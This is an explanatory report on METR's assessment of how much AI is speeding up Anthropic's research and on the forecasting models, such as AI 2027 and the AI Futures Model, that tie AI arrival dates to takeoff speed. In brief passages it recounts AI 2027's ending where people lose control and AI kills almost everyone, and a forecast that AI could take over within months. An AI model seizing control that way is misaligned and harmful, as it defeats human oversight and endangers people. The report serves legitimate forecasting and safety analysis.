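Anthropic also estimates how much AI is speeding up its own work in its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

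In its next report, published in August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because models had saturated its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

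METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

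Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from 2, but a reader of the public report could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, which would be a different situation. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

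### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did this review from 12 August to 29 October 2026, as part of a larger investigation. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration helped with the analysis. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

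METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team, and not everyone on it agreed with the overall judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

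The main public evidence is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on these benchmarks in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025. The table lists the published estimates.

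| Estimate of the speed-up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, index with newer internal models added | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

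The 95% interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not METR's choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 when METR changes its assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

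Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR dated each unreleased model by when most employees could use it, which made it comparable with models the public could buy.

These models help show whether progress jumped once or has continued at a faster pace. Suppose a company's index normally rises by 10 points a year. If one unusually good model adds another 10 points, the company gains 20 points that year and 10 the next. If its pace has doubled, it gains 20 points in both years. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models can still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible, but they come from one company and span only a few months.

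Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower factor of 1.4 across all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide to real ability.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

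METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR stresses that the estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff do not agree on the figure. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

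The interviews suggest how AI could have such an effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher explained that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

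METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and participants in METR's first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work. With the weights used above, a true 12-fold gain would also make research almost four times as fast without extra chips, which is more than METR thinks likely. The polls may still show that newer models help more than older ones, if employees exaggerated by about the same factor each time.

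For now, AI mostly assists people. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" in that direction. Recursive self-improvement in the strictest sense, which requires full autonomy, has therefore not begun at Anthropic.

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next twelve months. It examined limits on algorithmic improvements, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no sign of a significant bottleneck. METR has little confidence in this result because its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. If there is no bottleneck, AI's growing role in research could speed up progress further.

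Even if the pace of progress doubles, the feedback may be too weak to keep accelerating it. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a feedback loop with a strength of 0.5 would make progress settle at twice the old pace, whereas with a loop stronger than 1, progress would double in pace and keep accelerating. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether each new AI model adds more speed than the last, and one year of data is too little to establish that.

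### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

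The missing evidence might not settle the question even if Anthropic published it. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

METR disclosed two possible influences on that judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its access to AI companies. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

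### Whether computing power explains it

METR had Anthropic's internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In spring 2026 some observers suspected that Mythos Preview was so much better mainly because it was a much larger model. But AI companies had been increasing their training compute for years, and that growth had already contributed to the old rate of progress, so compute could explain a doubled rate only if it had started to grow faster.

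That leaves research compute, the computing power spent on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably increased it because of AI, and that much of the credit therefore belongs to the chips. He uses Greenblatt's formula:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, including the help it gets from AI, and C is research compute. Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive. Researchers then have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. If chips cost the same however many the company uses, it should keep adding them until C has also grown K-fold. At that point, the last chip is worth as much as it was at the start. Progress is then

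K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and chips for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives AI 44% of the total acceleration and research compute 36%, with other causes making up the remaining 20%.

For a doubled pace, these shares correspond to factors of about 1.36 from AI, 1.28 from research compute and 1.15 from everything else, which multiply to 2. AI would then need to make labour only 1.7 times as productive, compared with about 2.7 times if research compute had not grown in response. Tadepalli's explanation therefore requires less uplift than METR's guess seems to imply, which makes the doubled pace easier to believe.

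Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from data on its research compute. He also assumes that the price of additional computing power stays constant, though a company short of chips has to take them from training or from paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of his argument, that price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling in use for AI to get 80% of the joint credit. AI would also get 80% if Anthropic had been slow to move chips into research and had made less than a third of the optimal adjustment, which Tadepalli thinks unlikely after a whole year.

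The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI causing the acceleration. If Anthropic added research compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, the whole 80% would disappear without AI, as METR's guess implies. But 36% would also disappear without the extra chips. Tadepalli's division matters most for policy and forecasts. If he is right, a government could slow the acceleration by restricting research compute, and future gains would depend on how quickly Anthropic can get more chips.

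### Whether the acceleration is visible elsewhere

In September 2026 Naam questioned whether an intelligence explosion was under way, arguing that OpenAI's results on its own research tasks were flat. Epoch AI's public index did not show that the rate of improvement had doubled either. The best score on the index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, compared with an average of 14 since late 2024.

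These observations are compatible with METR's result. Naam's evidence came from OpenAI, whereas METR studied Anthropic, and public scores leave out the unreleased models that strengthened METR's case. A company that is behind its competitors can also progress faster than the frontier while it catches up. If that explains METR's result, the result would matter less for the industry, because the frontier would not be moving twice as fast.

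The type of task matters more. AECI measures work that can be specified clearly and graded by a computer or a language model. In METR's own tests, AI models were weaker at research that needs judgement, such as designing useful evaluations. If models have improved at such research no faster than before, Anthropic could double its progress on the index while its models become only slightly better at choosing what to research. The feedback would then be weaker than the index suggests.

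METR lists other reasons its estimate might be wrong. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. But the estimate could be too low if AI is about to automate more kinds of research, because the past year's average would not reflect this.

### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. A company meets the threshold under two conditions:

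1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. This is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

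METR's central estimate of 2 supports her, but it does not establish that the first condition is met. METR compared recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic's models had improved faster during an earlier period, progress would now have to be more than twice METR's baseline to meet the condition. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The words "or expects" make the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic could cross it by forecasting a doubling it has not yet observed.

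Tadepalli's argument makes the second condition harder to apply. If research compute produced 36% of the acceleration, it is unclear whether the policy would count that share as growth in computing power or as an effect of AI. But "plausibly" is a low standard, and METR's guess of 80% would meet it even with a wide margin of error.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied to METR the day the assessment came out. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would have exposed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown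 Calls* (2026).

McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised a report within weeks with the company's own analysis of its speed and its position under the policy. That report would need to include the fastest sustained rate before AI began to help in order to answer Cotra, because that figure is not in METR's public assessment.

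## Scenarios and simulations that join the arrival date to the takeoff speed

If AI already speeds up AI research, every later milestone, including human-level AI, will arrive sooner. Forecasts that treat the arrival date and the takeoff separately miss this effect. Since 2023, several forecasters have built models that calculate both from the same inputs. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project used one of these models to help predict that AI will take over AI research in 2027.

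### How a joint model works

A joint model repeats the same steps for each month or year:

1. Multiply the computing power of the largest training run by the efficiency of AI software. The product is effective compute.
2. Use effective compute to work out what share of research tasks AI can do.
3. Combine AI labour, human labour and computing power for experiments into total research effort.
4. Use research effort to work out how much the software improves, allowing for ideas getting harder to find.
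5. Start again with the better software, and note the date whenever AI reaches a milestone.

For example, suppose AI that can do all research tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of them. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year, with half of that growth coming from software. If automation doesn't speed up research, the 10,000-fold increase takes four years. Now suppose automation raises software progress to twice its starting speed after the first tenfold increase, four times after the second and eight times after the third. The four tenfold increases then take about 12, 8, 5 and 3 months, or a little over two years. Automation therefore brings the arrival date forward by about 20 months. When AI takes over the last tasks, effective compute is growing four or five times as fast as at the start.

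These models descend from the compute-centric model that Tom Davidson published at Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson replaced the single threshold for transformative AI in Cotra's biological anchors with a gradual takeover of tasks. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was that getting from the first to the second would require a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, and his median takeoff lasted about three years.

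A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that Davidson and Cotra were both close on spending and the price of computing, but far too low on algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year instead of 200%.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario that tells one detailed story of how events might unfold. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, people lose control and AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons by 2030, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts. In the other, AI does what its makers want, and power passes to a few technology executives and US officials.

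The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never the whole team's median for the intelligence explosion. When the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, began the project in mid-2024, his median was 2027, but by publication it was 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. A forecast with a long tail of late dates often has a median later than its most likely year. Scott Alexander, a co-author with a later median, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people read the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

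FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the project, disagreed with the dates and said so on the day of publication in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025).

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team replaced its separate models of the arrival date and the takeoff with a single one, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. It runs many simulations with different inputs and records when each reaches these milestones:

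- **Automated Coder (AC).** The leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).** AI can replace even the best human researchers.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

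To get from the first milestone to the second, AI needs research taste, the judgement to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

The model initially dated AC by extending METR's time horizons, which requires guessing what horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years of work at 80% success to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, that change alone moves AC about six months earlier.

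In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to estimate when AC will arrive. One extends the trend in AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which they prefer, extends the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 in August, expected uplift minus 1 to double every five months, and thought AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

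The doubling time is hard to estimate. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same calculation gives November 2027 instead of May 2028.

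In the full model, all three methods gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves. They acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs.

### How the medians moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
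|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | – | – |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

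The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the team now expected less speed-up from AI before that point. By April 2026, METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the team had assumed, and coding agents had become far more popular.

The milestones also differ between rows. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an AC, so the shift in Lifland's forecast towards later dates during 2025 was larger than the difference in years. An SAR is more capable than either, so the shift towards earlier dates in the last row is also larger than it looks. In August the team also decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its members had not agreed on whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown.

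The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August, Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland gave it a 90% chance by 2070. Each forecaster adjusts the model's results by judgement. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, because that helped in 2025, when the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%.

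### Grading AI 2027

The team also compares the *AI 2027* scenario with actual events and adjusts the scenario's dates for the difference in pace. In April 2026 it judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it raised that estimate to 70% to 90%. AC would arrive in mid-2027 if events moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if they moved at 60%.

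The scenario wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and that the leading US companies would secure themselves against insiders and major criminal groups. It put the gap between the two countries at about six months, which was close to the roughly seven months measured on the ECI.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's uplift to research, on which the whole scenario depends, was only 17% of the predicted value. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but not that AI speeds up research, so the objection to the overall grade was sound at the time.

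### The update of 10 November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic attributed about 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, therefore calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. This put uplift five months ahead of *AI 2027*, where it had previously been behind.

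Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. A rough calculation shows why. His August inputs imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 by November. Even if research consisted entirely of coding, the labour weight of 0.55 used earlier would make software progress 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, the model would need much higher uplift than the modellers thought likely.

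Cotra works through the same steps in reverse for a full doubling of progress. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so the whole increase has to come from better algorithms, which must arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the necessary uplift at about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. Her figure assumes that Anthropic did not add research chips in response. Tadepalli thinks it did, in which case much less uplift would be enough.

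Lifland and colleagues then forecast the date of an SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research done at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
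| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods leave out further acceleration from automation. The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. For uplift per ECI point, the December date comes from using the staff's estimates unadjusted, and the July date comes from assuming that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier.

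The last method runs the old model many times and keeps only the runs that reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. These runs usually have AI with the research taste of a median researcher by September, so an SAR follows soon after. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Filtering is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model is sound and only its inputs were wrong. But fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs pass the filter, and if the model is wrong, they may match November by accident and predict 2027 badly. The team looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion.

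Research taste is also difficult to extrapolate. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them, so the model's coding skill did not affect the result. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores show no speedup over the same period and double only about every 15 months. *TasteVal* also does not test how well models choose problems, which is part of research taste.

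The November update unanimously forecasts that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AGI, on a similarly demanding definition, to arrive in 2050 if it arrived this century.

The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause, because they think companies are not on track to make an SAR safe. If companies followed that advice and no SAR arrived in 2027, that would not show the forecast was wrong. The team also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

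### Other forecasts revised that month

| Forecaster | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, METR | A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | AI could take over within 6 to 12 months |
| Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | A big update towards superintelligence within one to two years |
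| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, newsletter writer | An SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not |

The entries describe different things. Cotra reports where a trend leads if the acceleration compounds, without claiming that it will. Christiano's 6 to 12 months is the time by which a takeover becomes possible, and according to Mother Jones, he spoke of "a reasonable chance" of disaster. His view is consistent with his older forecast of a "slow" takeoff, which always allowed growth to become extremely fast at the end.

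Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and he now says he was seriously wrong. Mowshowitz changed his view little, because he thought the AI companies' own statements had already made the acceleration clear. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

### The September paper

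A paper published in September 2026, before METR's report came out, warned that an intelligence explosion could fit a year of advances into weeks, according to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, wrote the paper with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

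They also call such an explosion far from certain, and say that limited computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. They want governments to be able to see how far AI research has been automated and to slow it if necessary. The paper shows that the idea has support well beyond the AI Futures Project, including inside the companies concerned. It is not evidence for a date of 2027, because its argument is about what could happen once AI reaches expert level.

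### One report behind many forecasts

Most of the November forecasts changed because of METR's report, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Lifland and colleagues call the report the biggest single influence on their update, and several of their extrapolations also use data from Anthropic. These forecasters could not check most of METR's strongest evidence because of Anthropic's redactions.

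Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2028, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if superintelligence will arrive by then as if it won't. Her probability should rise to 43%. Five independent pieces of evidence that strong would raise it to 98%. But if the evidence is a report that five experts have also read, their opinions add little to it, though their agreement suggests that she hasn't misread it.

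The forecasters also influence one another. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft, and Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. They are therefore more likely than strangers to share a mistake, although these ties don't make their reasoning wrong.

There is some separate support. According to 80,000 Hours, Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced after testing it on public data. Anthropic, which has seen all the evidence, has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

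### Forecasters who did not move

Ord accepts the published scores but interprets them differently. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Excluding that jump, he calculates that Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, it contributed a factor of 1.3. This is about what Kokotajlo's August inputs imply, so the old model would need no correction. Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He is right that Ord's argument does not address the redacted evidence, but only METR and Anthropic know how strong that evidence is.

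In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with work inside AI companies. The original *AI 2027* overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not other inputs, such as staff and chips for experiments.

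The most detailed data from another company suggest a smaller effect. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that answer implies that the agents multiply output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With the same weights as before, overall progress would be less than 1.2 times as fast as without the agents.

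OpenAI's training figures measure how well its models predict text they have not seen, which Pachocki considers the best guide to progress in AI. Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* how the models barely improved by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly in 2026. Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on little text.

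If the curve is right, a second company has accelerated, and this evidence does not depend on METR. But OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki still thinks AI-driven research could bring a rapid succession of fundamental advances in training "as soon as 2027".
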